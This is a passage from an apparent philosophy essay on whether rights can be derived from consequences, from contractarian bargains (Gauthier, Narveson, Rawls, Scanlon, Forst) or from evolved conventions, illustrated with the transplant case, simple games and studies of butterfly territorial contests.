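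These adjustments produce the expected answers, but they seem to focus wrongly on the surgeon's record of killings, when the healthy person would complain about what the surgeon did to her. A duty to keep one's own record clean need not be owed to anyone else, so the theory still has to explain why the surgeon owes this duty to her.

### Does the rewriting explain anything?

Philosophers have turned these adjustments into a general method, which Peterson describes by quoting Douglas Portmore. The method is to take whatever is relevant, under a given theory, to whether an act is right and treat it as relevant to how good the outcome is. For example, a Kantian who thinks lying is always wrong can rank every outcome in which she lies below every outcome in which she tells the truth. She can then obey the rule against lying by choosing the best available outcome.

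Peterson argues that one can rewrite every moral theory like this. This suggests an argument for consequentialism, namely that it can accommodate rights, duties and virtues, whereas theories based on those things can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences. But the argument supports consequentialism only in a sense so broad that it is compatible with any view about what to do. Peterson accepts that consequentialism in this sense therefore has virtually no practical implications, and thinks its value lies in the precision it brings to moral theory.

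Theories of good outcomes can probably also be rewritten as theories of duty. Peterson says they can't, because standard theories of rights and duties forbid murdering a friend whatever the consequences, and so can't match a theory that sometimes permits it. But a theory could contain a single duty, to bring about the best outcome. That theory would be unusual, but so is a theory of good outcomes that ranks every lie at the bottom.

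If the surgeon's ranking comes from a prior belief that she must not kill the healthy person, it can't explain that belief, and the premises already include the right, expressed as a number. Similarly, one could correctly restate the rules of chess by giving every legal move a score of 1 and every illegal move a score of 0, and telling players to maximise their score. The scores wouldn't explain why bishops move diagonally, because they come from the rules.

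Regan presses this objection against Sen. Consequentialists hoped to explain which acts are right by saying which outcomes are good. If "bad from the surgeon's point of view" only means that she must not bring the outcome about, it doesn't explain why she must not. Sen meant that the badness of an outcome can depend on one's position, as beauty can. Mount Everest can be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east, and both judgements can be objectively true. Regan replies that different light reaches the eye in the two places, and that he can find nothing similar to explain how one event could be morally worse from one position than from another.

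Even if it could, Regan asks, why should the surgeon act on the value an outcome has from her position when she knows it has a different value from someone else's? He admits that this argument is weaker than his others, and it does seem to require too much. A father who feeds his child first hardly needs a further reason to act as that child's father. But this defence relies on the relation between father and child. A similar defence of the surgeon would have to rely on her relation to the person she would be killing, and a claim-right is a relation of just that kind.

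Relative values also have awkward effects on advice. Suppose the surgeon asks a colleague whether she may kill one person to prevent five murders. Under the theory, she may not. But for the colleague, any of the six killings would be done by somebody else, and one killing is better than five. So the colleague ought to tell her to go ahead, while knowing that she would be acting wrongly. Regan notes that one could add a separate rule requiring honest advice, but then the theory would no longer rest entirely on consequences.

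Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) reserves "consequentialism" for theories that give everyone the same goals. If someone insists on showing respect herself, even when this leads to less respect overall, Pettit describes her as promoting her own respectful conduct and counts her as a non-consequentialist, while Portmore would call her a consequentialist. The choice of label doesn't affect whether her reasons already include a right.

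Korsgaard (1993) has a deeper objection. She thinks moral philosophers, even those who attack utilitarianism, still assume that the purpose of morality is to bring something about. In her view, morality is about how people should relate to one another. A rewritten theory can rank outcomes so that the surgeon always does what she owes the healthy person, but under that theory she is producing the best available state of the world. This seems to leave out that she owes it to someone.

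### Why not commit one violation to prevent five?

Rights theorists can't dismiss the case of the five murders just by rejecting the idea that we should minimise violations. Most of them agree that five murders are worse than one. If five people were about to be murdered in one house and one person in another, and the surgeon could send the police to only one house, they would want him to send them to the five. It is puzzling, then, that they would forbid him to commit one murder when that is the only way to prevent five.

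In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) finds a good reason to let people sometimes pursue their own projects instead of the best overall outcome, but no comparable reason to forbid them to produce the best outcome. If the surgeon does nothing, whatever makes a violation objectionable seems to be present five times over.

In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), Eric Mack tries to derive the prohibition from the permission. He argues that if a person need not sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, others may not suppress her exercise of this freedom, even when doing so would serve the overall good. This adds a duty on others to her permission to refuse. But the murderers would suppress the same freedom in five people, so Mack still needs a reason why the surgeon should refrain from suppressing it rather than try to minimize the number of people who lose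 it.

The puzzle looks less strange in the case of a promise. Suppose Anna has promised to water Ben's plants. She could persuade five acquaintances to keep similar promises to other people, but only by spending the evening on the phone and letting Ben's plants die. Ben would not be satisfied to hear that more promises had been kept overall, because Anna promised to water his plants, not to increase the number of promises kept. She can regret that the others will break their promises, but that doesn't release her from her own.

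People find this easier to accept because they can see the point of promises that work this way. Ben could not rely on Anna if she were free to break her word whenever this would help others keep theirs. Scanlon's concern with control suggests a similar point about killing. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, anyone who wanted the healthy person dead could threaten to murder five others and leave the surgeon to do the killing. A rule that forbids her to give in makes such threats less useful. But like other arguments from good effects, this one is weaker when she can be sure nobody will ever learn what she did.

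A rights theorist who believes that the surgeon simply owes it to the healthy person not to kill her has a reason against the killing that doesn't depend on whether it stays secret. But the theorist can't support this belief by saying how terrible it is when people are murdered, because that is also a reason to kill one person to save the five.

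## Do rights follow from what people would agree to?

Perhaps the surgeon and the healthy person would both agree to a rule against killing, since each would give up the freedom to kill in return for safety. If the right to life comes from such an agreement, the surgeon owes her duty to the healthy person because anyone who breaks an agreement wrongs the other party. In the most ambitious form of this idea, contractarianism, the parties care only about their own advantage, so the premises seem to contain no morality.

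### Hobbes's problem

Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in a war of all against all. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so everyone has somebody to fear and may decide it is safest to attack first.

Philosophers now often explain this with the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed. Suppose that two neighbours in the state of nature, Erik and Faye, can each keep the peace or raid the other's food store. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, describes a game with these payoffs:

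| | Faye keeps the peace | Faye raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Erik keeps the peace** | Erik 2, Faye 2 | Erik −3, Faye 3 |
| **Erik raids** | Erik 3, Faye −3 | Erik 1, Faye 1 |

If Faye keeps the peace, Erik gets 3 by raiding and 2 by leaving her alone. If she raids, he gets 1 by raiding and loses 3 otherwise. So whatever she does, he does better by raiding, and the same is true of her. They both raid and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by keeping the peace. Promising to keep the peace doesn't help, because each of them does better by breaking the promise.

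Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to punish people who break their agreements. If the ruler takes 5 units from anyone who raids, keeping the peace becomes the better choice whatever the other person does. But the philosopher Jean Hampton doubted that people as Hobbes described them could escape the war this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, she argued that if greed and fear cause the war, people will still be greedy and afraid after they agree to obey, and if rational calculation causes it, the same calculation will lead them to break the agreement.

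Even if the ruler keeps order, the resulting protection is not a natural right, because it depends on enforcement. It also gives the surgeon no reason to spare the healthy person when nobody will find out.

### Is it rational to keep the peace?

Gauthier looked for a reason to keep agreements even when no one would be punished for breaking them. For years he had thought that self-interest could never justify accepting a real sacrifice. He changed his mind when he began to compare whole ways of choosing as well as single choices.

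A "conditional cooperator" keeps the peace with people she expects to keep it, and raids people she expects to raid. When two cooperators meet and recognise each other, each gets 2. An egoist who always raids gets only 1 from cooperators who recognise him. So a self-interested person would choose to become a conditional cooperator, and would then keep the peace even when she could gain by raiding. Gauthier stresses that this reasoning doesn't depend on protecting one's reputation, and that it would apply to someone who faced such a choice only once in her life.

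The argument depends on how well people can tell cooperators from egoists. Suppose half the population are cooperators, who always recognise their own kind but mistake an egoist for a cooperator with probability m. If people meet at random, a cooperator gets 1.5 − 2m on average, and an egoist gets 1 + m. Cooperators do better than egoists only if m is less than one sixth. If nearly everyone is a cooperator, they do better as long as m is less than about one half.

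Gauthier admits that pretending to be a cooperator can sometimes be rational, but replies that other people may be too good at detecting pretenders, or that keeping up the pretence may be too great a strain. These are sensible points about ordinary people, but they give a gifted liar no reason to be honest.

Another difficulty is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition without being rational to act on it. The utilitarian surgeon who resolved never to kill a patient faced the same problem. Suppose an employer can read minds and gives permanent jobs only to people who sincerely intend to sing the company song at home every morning. It might be worth forming that intention to get the job, but once the job is safe, it is hard to see any reason to sing.

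Gauthier later changed his account of rationality. According to a review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his late essays replace the aim of maximising one's own gains with cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual raiding fails this test because both neighbours could have had 2. The new account therefore gives each of them a reason to keep the peace, but an egoist will ask why he should accept it. Michael Moehler had a similar complaint about the earlier theory, which he thought already built morality into practical reason.

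Nicholas Southwood objects that contractarians give people the wrong kind of reason. If the surgeon's only mistake in killing her patient was to misjudge her own long-term advantage, she should feel annoyed with herself rather than guilty, as she might after selling shares too early. Part of Gauthier's answer is that people who live by fair and mutually beneficial rules come to care about those rules and about one another. They probably do, but then the guilt comes from what they have learned to care about, not from the argument that cooperating is rational.

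### Peace in exchange for peace

The philosopher Jan Narveson uses the contractarian method to derive a particular right. His argument in *A Contractarian Case for Libertarianism* runs roughly as follows:

1. People have different aims, and almost anyone is able to ruin almost anyone else's life.
2. A rule for everyone has to be one that each person has reason to accept, so each person has a veto.
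3. Giving up violence costs each person something, but each gains more when everyone else gives it up too.
4. So everyone has reason to accept a general duty not to attack others or make them worse off, except in defence.
5. A right is whatever puts others under a duty. So everyone has a right to liberty.

Hobbes thought that only a government could provide peace. Narveson points out that most early communities had no government, yet had moral rules and were mostly peaceful. He concludes that the basic agreement is a moral one that people can use to judge governments, so the right he derives exists prior to law.

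Narveson thinks people have no enforceable duty to help the needy, because refusing to help a starving man leaves him no worse off than he was. But self-interested people might well agree to a duty of easy rescue. If throwing a rope leaves the rescuer 1 unit worse off and the person in the water 1,000 units better off, anyone who might fall in has a reason to want this duty. Narveson answers that societies that compel people to do a lot for others end up poor. Heavy taxes may have that effect, but a duty to throw a rope would hardly do so.

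His argument for property has a different problem. He says that an attack on someone's possessions is an attack on the person, because the owner can defend them and the thief will then have to fight her. But suppose Faye fences off a meadow where Erik has always picked berries. If he climbs the fence and she tries to stop him, each will have to fight the other. We can't tell which of them is the aggressor without first knowing whether Faye has a right to the meadow. *Liberties, Not Rights* makes a related criticism of Gauthier and Nozick, that their principles leave people free to use many things but give them few rights against interference by others.

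The timing of the agreement also matters. Someone who knows she is healthy will veto a rule that lets surgeons kill her for her organs. But five patients who will soon die without transplants have little to gain from peace, and could veto a rule that protects her. If people agree before anyone knows who will fall ill, they may prefer whichever rule gives them the best chance of survival, which in the transplant case is the rule that permits the killing.

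Nobody ever made this agreement. Hume pointed out that people would not be bound by their ancestors' consent, and Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Contractarians usually reply that they imagine the bargain only to find out what reason requires. This is fair, but it gives up an attraction of the theory. If the surgeon never made a deal with the healthy person, she can't wrong that person by breaking one, so contractarians need another explanation of why she owes that person the duty.

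### Dividing ten units

Peace is the simplest thing people could agree on. They also have to settle who gets what, and the outcome depends heavily on what each person would have without an agreement.

Suppose that Erik and Faye can harvest ten sacks of grain a year if they come to terms. They give each person what he or she would have had without a deal, and divide the rest equally. If they would have had a and b sacks without a deal, Erik gets

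a + (10 − a − b)/2.

If Erik and Faye would each have 2 sacks without a deal, 6 of the 10 are left to share equally, and each ends up with 5. If Erik would have 6 and Faye none, 4 are left to share, so he gets 8 and she gets 2. If Erik would have all 10 anyway, there is nothing to share and he has no reason to deal with her.

Gauthier's rule gives the same answers here. It measures each person's concession as the share they give up of the most they could hope to gain from the deal, and it chooses the terms that make the largest concession as small as possible. In the second case, Erik and Faye could each hope to gain at most 4 sacks and each gains 2, so each concedes half. The rule treats them alike, but it can't correct for an unfair starting point.

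Erik might have 6 sacks without a deal because he is the better farmer, or because he takes Faye's grain at knifepoint. A contractarian who accepts both starting points rewards people for being dangerous. Rawls called the resulting principle "to each according to his threat advantage". In the town that enslaves five of its hundred inhabitants, the other ninety-five have 11 units of happiness each and would have only 10 if they freed the slaves. If they are strong enough to keep them without risk, they gain nothing by bargaining with the slaves.

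In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) therefore rules out some starting points. He adapts Locke's condition of leaving "enough, and as good" for others. His version, the proviso, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens somebody else's. Erik violates it if, by dealing with Faye, he ends up better off than he would have been without her and leaves her worse off than she would have been without him.

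Suppose each of them would have grown 2 sacks alone, but Erik has 6 and Faye none because he robs her and makes her work for him. He is better off than he would be alone, and she is worse off. The proviso forbids this, so they have to bargain from 2 sacks each, and they end up with 5 each. The proviso would also free the town's slaves. But if Erik would have grown 6 sacks alone and Faye none, he has taken nothing from her, so they bargain from 6 and 0, and he still gets 8.

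### Is the proviso already a right?

Gauthier uses the proviso to derive the right to one's own body and abilities. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) sets out the reasoning. Faye could use her own abilities if Erik weren't there, so using them doesn't take advantage of him. Erik could not use Faye's abilities if she weren't there, and when he uses them against her will, he usually stops her from using them herself. He therefore gains by making her worse off, which the proviso forbids. The same reasoning protects the healthy person. The five patients would die if she had never come to the hospital, and they can gain from her organs only by making her far worse off.

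This does derive bodily rights from a rule that doesn't mention them. But the rule limits what Erik may do to Faye. If he owes it to her to obey the rule, then she has a claim-right against him before any bargaining starts, and the premises contain a right. If he doesn't owe it to her, Gauthier has to explain why a self-interested man should obey it.

He needs to show that the proviso is part of rational bargaining. One argument is that people won't keep agreements based on force. Suppose Erik stops beating Faye in return for her promise to work for him willingly. Once he has thrown away his whip, she has no reason to go on working. So if Erik wants a lasting bargain, he has to offer terms she would have accepted without the beatings.

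This works if Erik has to throw away the whip. If he can keep it in a cupboard, Faye has a good reason to keep her promise. She might refuse every offer based on his past violence, but in the case where they start from 6 and 0, each of them would end up with 2 fewer sacks if she refused. Erik could just as easily refuse every offer that ignores his strength, and self-interest alone doesn't seem to favour her refusal over his. A contractarian can't object that Erik has no business profiting from violence before explaining why violence is wrong.

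Hubin and Lambeth also doubt that the proviso picks out the correct rights. In one of their cases, a cruel man owns slaves who would otherwise belong to an even crueller neighbour. They are better off than they would be in his absence, so he does not violate the proviso. In another case, a doctor drugs people so that they work for him at night. They wake up fully rested and never learn what happened. If only the effects on their lives count, he has not made them worse off.

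Gauthier could answer that he measures how well off people are by whether they get what they want, and these people don't want anybody to use their bodies in this way. But then the proviso forbids too much. Suppose two farmers live in the same valley, and each would rather live there alone than be the worse farmer. The better farmer enjoys outdoing his neighbour, so he is better off than he would be alone, and his neighbour is worse off. He seems to violate the proviso just by farming well. Gauthier avoids this result by assuming that the parties take no interest in how others are doing. Hubin and Lambeth reply that real people do take an interest, so it is unclear why an agreement among people who don't should be rational for them.

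The cases clearly differ because the doctor takes something that belongs to his victims, while the farmer takes nothing that belongs to his neighbour. But repairing the proviso with this distinction would rely on the rights that Gauthier was trying to derive.

### People with nothing to offer

If Erik can harvest all ten sacks without Faye, a self-interested bargain gives her nothing. Many people are in her position relative to someone else. An infant can neither threaten anyone nor offer anything in return for not being killed. Narveson himself lists infants and severely disabled people among the exceptions to Hobbes's claim that anyone can kill anyone. He says that the right to liberty belongs to all those for whom peace is better than war. Peace is better for an infant, but adults would risk nothing in a war against infants.

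Most infants will grow up and become useful partners, so adults who expect to live long have some reason to look after them. This argument applies better to a healthy baby than to a dying one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to extend the argument.

Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute if others make reasonable adjustments, and that everyone gains when they do. For those who can't, he proposes an insurance scheme that guarantees decent care to anybody who needs it. Healthy people might well join, since anyone can have an accident. But people who know they are healthy won't want to pay the same premiums as people who are already ill. They would agree to equal premiums only if they didn't know which group they were in, and contractarians let their bargainers know who they are.

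Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis think contractarians have too narrow an idea of what people contribute. Agreements are easier to keep when people trust one another, and some people who depend on others for care can help build that trust by trusting others. But a person in a permanent coma can't do this, and neither can a newborn with only a few days to live.

The most promising reply on behalf of children and animals appeals to the people who love them. Andrew Cohen suggests that Bob might refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog. Parents could similarly insist on rights for their children. The agreement can give the child a claim of her own, so the duties need not be owed only to her parents. This would protect nearly all children, and some protections probably came about in a similar way. But an orphan whom nobody cares about would have no rights, even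 though she needs them most. Julia Tanner adds that people may insist on protection for others only as long as it doesn't conflict with their own interests.

Contractarians can explain why most people would find it worthwhile to respect the rights of most others. To show that all living human beings have those rights, they must add a reason to include people whom others would lose little by leaving out.

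### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

Rawls tried to make the agreement fair by taking away the knowledge that lets people exploit their advantages. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined an "original position" in which people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, and some basic interests they all share. They don't know who they will turn out to be. Erik can't insist on 8 sacks if he doesn't know whether he is Erik or Faye.

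Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose two principles of justice. The first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and freedom of the person. The second allows economic inequalities only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the worst off do as well as possible.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar choice to defend utilitarianism. *Original position arguments* explains that he thought people who know nothing about their position should treat every position as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected utility. This leads them to the principle of average utility.

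One can see the difference in the town with five slaves. Someone who has an equal chance of being each inhabitant can expect 10 units of happiness without slavery. With slavery, the expected happiness is

0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 0 = 10.45.

If these figures are correct, Harsanyi's chooser therefore prefers slavery. Rawls's chooser compares the worst position under each arrangement, 10 without slavery and 0 with it, and rejects slavery. Choosing this way is called the "maximin" rule because it makes the minimum as large as possible.

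So the veil does not by itself produce rights. Both men use one and count everyone equally, but they disagree about whether people behind the veil should assign equal probabilities to the positions and gamble on the average. Rawls said these people had no basis for any probabilities. He also thought that they could secure a satisfactory life without gambling, would care little for anything beyond that, and could lose something intolerable if they gambled.

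Harsanyi could reply that the figures should already reflect how terrible slavery is. If a slave's life is worth −10, the expected happiness with slavery falls to 9.95, and his chooser rejects it too. He could add that maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, since someone who followed it would never cross a road to collect a fortune. Rawls agreed that it is usually a bad rule and defended it only for this unusual choice. According to Gaus (2015), Rawls relied less on maximin in his later work and appealed more to what is reasonable.

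Rawls has the better case if basic liberties are so important that no ordinary gain could make up for losing them. But then their importance explains most of the result, since people behind the veil who know they have an overriding interest in freedom would naturally choose to protect it.

Dworkin thought that the theory assumed a right at an even deeper level. Rawls excludes knowledge of wealth, talent and social position because it would be unfair for people to benefit from them when choosing principles of justice. In Dworkin's view, this makes sense only if everyone has a natural right to equal concern and respect. Rawls could instead begin with the claim that an unfair procedure is a bad way to choose principles. He wouldn't yet be saying that anyone owes anyone anything. But Harsanyi could accept that claim too, and he reached a conclusion that contains no basic rights.

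The original position gives little help with the transplant case. Harsanyi's chooser might turn out to be any of the six people, so she would permit the killing because it improves her chance of survival, provided it has no wider effects. Maximin doesn't settle the matter, because whoever is worst off dies either way. Rawls would say that his principles apply to a society's main institutions, and that freedom of the person rules out compulsory organ-taking. This is plausible, but he has to justify the priority of that freedom by something other than the wish to avoid the worst outcome.

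People who have nothing to offer are a problem for Rawls as well. Stark points out in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls seems to avoid the difficulty by grounding people's claims in their personhood, but that he also accepts Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability. That condition seems to exclude people who depend on others for care.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

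Scanlon doesn't use a veil of ignorance. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The people considering these principles know who they are, and they want to find rules they can justify to one another rather than to bargain.

To apply the test to a rule, we compare the burdens it would place on each person who has to live with it with those that people would bear under the alternatives. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so nobody can add up the small complaints of a large group to outweigh one person's serious complaint. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and the only way to rescue him at once is to interrupt a football match that millions are watching. None of the viewers has an objection as serious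 as his, however many of them there are.

The test gives the correct result in the town. Each slave loses 10 units from slavery, while each of the others would lose only 1 if the slaves were freed, so the slaves can reasonably reject slavery even though it raises the total. The test also explains better than the general happiness does why the slaveholders wrong the slaves in particular, because the slaves are the people they can't justify their actions to. It doesn't require anyone to have something to offer. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object on behalf of someone who can't speak for herself, so an infant's interests can count in full.

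The transplant case is harder. The healthy person objects to a rule that permits the killing because she would lose her life. But each of the five patients can object to a rule that forbids it because he would lose his, and each of these losses is equal to hers. Scanlon doesn't let the five combine their complaints, so they can't outweigh hers by number, but this doesn't show that her complaint outweighs any of theirs.

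Scanlon's treatment of ties seems to support the patients' case. He thinks someone who can save either one stranger or two others must save the two, since otherwise the second person's life would make no difference to the decision. If the healthy person's complaint is as strong as one patient's, the other four patients seem to break the tie in favour of killing her.

So Scanlon has to explain why her complaint is stronger than the patients'. He could appeal to her loss of control over her own body, as he did in his earlier paper, but illness also takes away the patients' control over their lives. He could also appeal to people's mistrust of surgeons, but a dying patient has a more serious complaint than anyone who fears surgeons.

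The result also depends on whether people judge a rule before or after they know how it affects them. Beforehand, each of the six might welcome the rule that improves her chance of survival, in which case nobody could reasonably reject it. Afterwards, the healthy person can object that she dies under the rule. Many contractualists think that only considering objections of this second kind respects each person's actual life. But the five patients can object in the same way to a rule that lets them die.

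The obvious answer, which most people find convincing, is that the surgeon would be taking the healthy person's organs and that the patients have no claim to them. Anyone who gives this answer has used the healthy person's right to her organs to decide which rule people may reject.

### Does the agreement do any work?

This is one form of a more general objection, that contractualism is redundant. Torturing a child for fun is wrong, and everyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. But the reason for rejecting the principle is that torture is cruel and agonising, and that seems enough to make it wrong. On this view, we learn nothing more by asking what people could agree to.

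Scanlon can answer that pain is a reason for rejecting a principle, but isn't by itself a reason for calling an act wrong. A dentist may cause as much pain as a bully does. Whether the dentist acts wrongly depends on how that pain compares with what people could complain of under a rule that forbade painful treatment. The test also makes a difference because of what it leaves out. Unlike Scanlon, a utilitarian would count the viewers' disappointment and might leave the technician where he is.

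I think this answer succeeds in many ordinary cases. When the burdens are clearly unequal, as in the town, a contractualist can list them without mentioning rights, and comparing them leads to a conclusion that wasn't in the list. The charge is much stronger when, as in the transplant case, the burdens are equal and only a prior claim to something can distinguish them.

Scanlon excludes totals from the comparison because he thinks wrongness concerns what people can justify to one another, and no one can justify anything to a total. But a utilitarian can agree that people should have good reasons for what they do and still deny that they must give each individual a reason that answers her own complaint. If the surgeon owes the healthy person such a reason, the healthy person has a claim-right to it.

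### Forst's right to justification

The philosopher Rainer Forst accepts this consequence and makes it his starting point. He holds that every person has one basic right, the right to justification. Under this right, nobody may subject others to rules or actions without reasons that those others could not reasonably reject. The reasons must be reciprocal, so a person may not claim anything that she denies to others, or simply assume that others share her interests and values. They must also be general, so she may not leave out the objections of anyone affected.

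Forst uses this right to construct the others. A ruler who tortures dissidents can't offer them a reciprocal reason, because he claims a protection for himself that he denies them. A majority that wants to impose its religion can't justify doing so by saying the religion is true, because the minority doesn't accept that it is. People also need political rights, since otherwise they can't demand reasons from those who govern them or help decide which reasons are good enough.

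This doesn't meet the requirement that the premises contain no right, and Forst doesn't claim it does. Replacing a long list of rights with a single one would still be a considerable achievement. It would also answer part of Bentham's complaint that rights are simply asserted, because each new right would need reciprocal and general reasons.

Forst also has an argument for the basic right. Anyone who says that a moral rule binds other people implies that there are reasons for it which they could accept, so people who make moral claims are already committed to justifying them. But a person can be committed to having reasons without owing them to anyone. An astronomer who announces the age of a star implies that she has evidence, and she makes a mistake if she has none, but a passer-by has no right to see it. And a ruler who gives orders without making moral claims has not committed himself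 to justifying anything.

Even if the surgeon's patients all have a right to justification, it is not clear that this right protects the healthy one. The five dying patients can offer her a reason that looks reciprocal, since they would accept a rule permitting such killings if they were healthy and she were dying. She can offer them one too, since she would accept a rule against such killings if she were ill.

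## Can respect for rights arise without any agreement?

Nobody signed the agreements that contract theorists imagine. David Hume thought that people could learn to respect one another's possessions without signing anything. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he gives the example of two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other does, and they keep time although neither has promised to.

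Hume thought rules about possessions develop in the same way. If you and I leave each other's goods alone, we both do better than if we keep taking them. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, quotes his remark that such a rule "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", as people repeatedly find out what happens when they break it. Hume thought languages and money began like this too. All of these are conventions, regularities that each person has reason to follow because the others do. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, the ideas of property, right and obligation arise only after the convention does, so Hume doesn't need them to explain it.

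His convention covers external goods, which cause the most trouble because they change hands so easily. He thought people's bodies needed it less, since an attacker can injure someone's body but gains nothing he can use. That is no longer true, because transplant surgery would let the five patients use the healthy person's heart, lungs and kidneys.

The rowing example also makes the problem look too easy. Both men want to cross the water, and if only one of them rows, the boat goes round in circles. But when two people want the same sack of grain, each would rather be the one who gets it.

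### Fighters and yielders

Biologists study such conflicts with the hawk–dove game. Two animals meet over something they both want. A "hawk" always fights for it. A "dove" gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. Skyrms, an American philosopher who uses the game to study the social contract, gives these payoffs:

| | Against a fighter | Against a yielder |
|---|---|---|
| **A fighter gets** | 0 | 4 |
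| **A yielder gets** | 1 | 2 |

Fighters do well when they are rare, because they take everything from yielders. When nearly everyone fights, it is better to yield and get 1 than to fight and get 0. If a proportion p of the population are fighters, a fighter gets 4(1 − p) on average, and a yielder gets

p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

These amounts are equal when p is two thirds, and the population settles there. Each animal then gets 4/3 on average, and four encounters in nine are fights that leave both animals with nothing.

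In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker considered animals that notice which of them was there first and so could follow the rule "fight as owner, yield as intruder". If each animal is the owner in half of its encounters, one that follows the rule among others that do gets 4 as owner and 1 as intruder, an average of 2.5. A constant fighter in this population gets 4 as owner but 0 as intruder, because owners fight back, so it averages 2. A constant yielder gets 2 as owner and 1 as intruder, an average of 1.5. Neither can spread, so the rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone follows it.

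The rule can also arise where no one yet follows it. In the population with two-thirds fighters, a few animals that follow it do as well as everyone else, and better when they meet each other, so they gradually become more common. None of them has to promise anything, foresee the result or care about the others. Gauthier's two neighbours always gained by raiding each other, so he needed a special reason for them to stop. Here an intruder who expects the owner to fight already has a reason to leave. She has that reason only if a fight is worse for her than leaving with little, so the argument doesn't apply to someone who will starve without the grain.

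### Why owners and not intruders?

Now suppose the animals follow the opposite rule, "yield as owner, fight as intruder". Each gets 1 as owner and 4 as intruder, which again averages 2.5. A constant fighter among them averages 2 and a constant yielder 1.5, as before, so the reverse rule is just as stable. In a population divided between the two rules, animals that follow different rules average only 1 when they meet, so whichever rule is more common takes over.

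People sometimes follow rules of the reverse kind. At the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, drivers entering the roundabout have priority over drivers already on it. In principle, a rule could be based on any difference that both sides can see. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, suggest a rule that whoever is facing the sun gives way.

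Among animals the reverse rule is extremely rare. Kokko and her co-authors knew of only two species that seemed to follow it, a social spider and a fish called the goldeye, which researchers had observed in captivity. They built a model to explain why. The simple game has fixed payoffs, but in their model the numbers of rivals and vacant territories depend on how much the animals fight. An animal without a territory can challenge an owner or wait for one to die. The more of these animals fight, the more of them die, and the sooner those that wait will find a vacancy. Owners have no similar reason to stop defending their territories.

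The reverse rule was still stable in this model whenever complete respect for owners was, but evolution seldom led to it. The researchers ran the model 1,000 times under randomly chosen conditions, always starting with a population in which everyone fought. In 592 cases the animals came to respect owners, at least partly. In 398 they went on fighting, and in 10 they adopted the reverse rule. So respect for owners may be less arbitrary than the simple game suggests. But this explanation relies on facts about breeding territories, and it doesn't help us choose between, say, a law that leaves a farm to the eldest child and one that divides it among all the children.

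### Butterflies in a wood

The zoologist Nick Davies began the most famous test of the owner rule by accident. In the summer of 1976 he spent a little over a month watching speckled wood butterflies near Oxford, and he told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he did not know the theory at the time. Males perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. When another male arrives, the two spiral upwards for a few seconds, and then the intruder leaves.

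Davies caught owners in a net, waited until another male had settled in the sunspot, and released the old owner. The newcomer won every time, even when it had been there for only a minute or two and the old owner had held the place for hours. To check whether the net had weakened the old owners, he also released some into empty sunspots, and they quickly took possession again. In five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the first noticing. When the two met, each in the position of an owner, they fought much harder than usual.

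This looked like a pure convention, and researchers in other fields noticed. In a 2007 article on private property, quoted by Econlib (2013), the economist Herbert Gintis wrote that perhaps no test of the theory was more "elegant and unambiguous".

By then biologists had good reasons to doubt it. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed the same species and saw serious fights, which lasted 50 to 85 seconds on average early in the season. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report that owners who returned to a sunspot and found another male there usually won it back. After experiments on two populations, Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that these butterflies do not use ownership as an arbitrary signal. More aggressive males tend to become owners, and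 winning makes them more likely to win again. The experiments also ruled out the suggestion that owners win because the sun has warmed them.

Motivation also affects who wins. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) reports that in an enclosure with a single sunspot, the male holding the sunspot mated about twice as often as his rival. A Bug Blog (2011) describes a later experiment in which males that had been losing their contests spent time with females in a sunspot, and about half of them then won. The felt-tip spots Davies used to tell his butterflies apart may also have influenced the contests. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes a study in which males with a red spot won more often than males with a green one, and Davies regrets not checking for this.

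He now thinks he accepted the theory too quickly. Sunspots were plentiful that summer, "almost like seats on a bus", and it made little sense to fight over one when another would soon be free.

Birds do not seem to follow a pure convention either. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of great tits and released them after other pairs had moved in. Long and sometimes violent contests followed, and the new pair was more likely to win the longer it had held the territory. If ownership alone decided these contests, a few extra days of it should make no difference.

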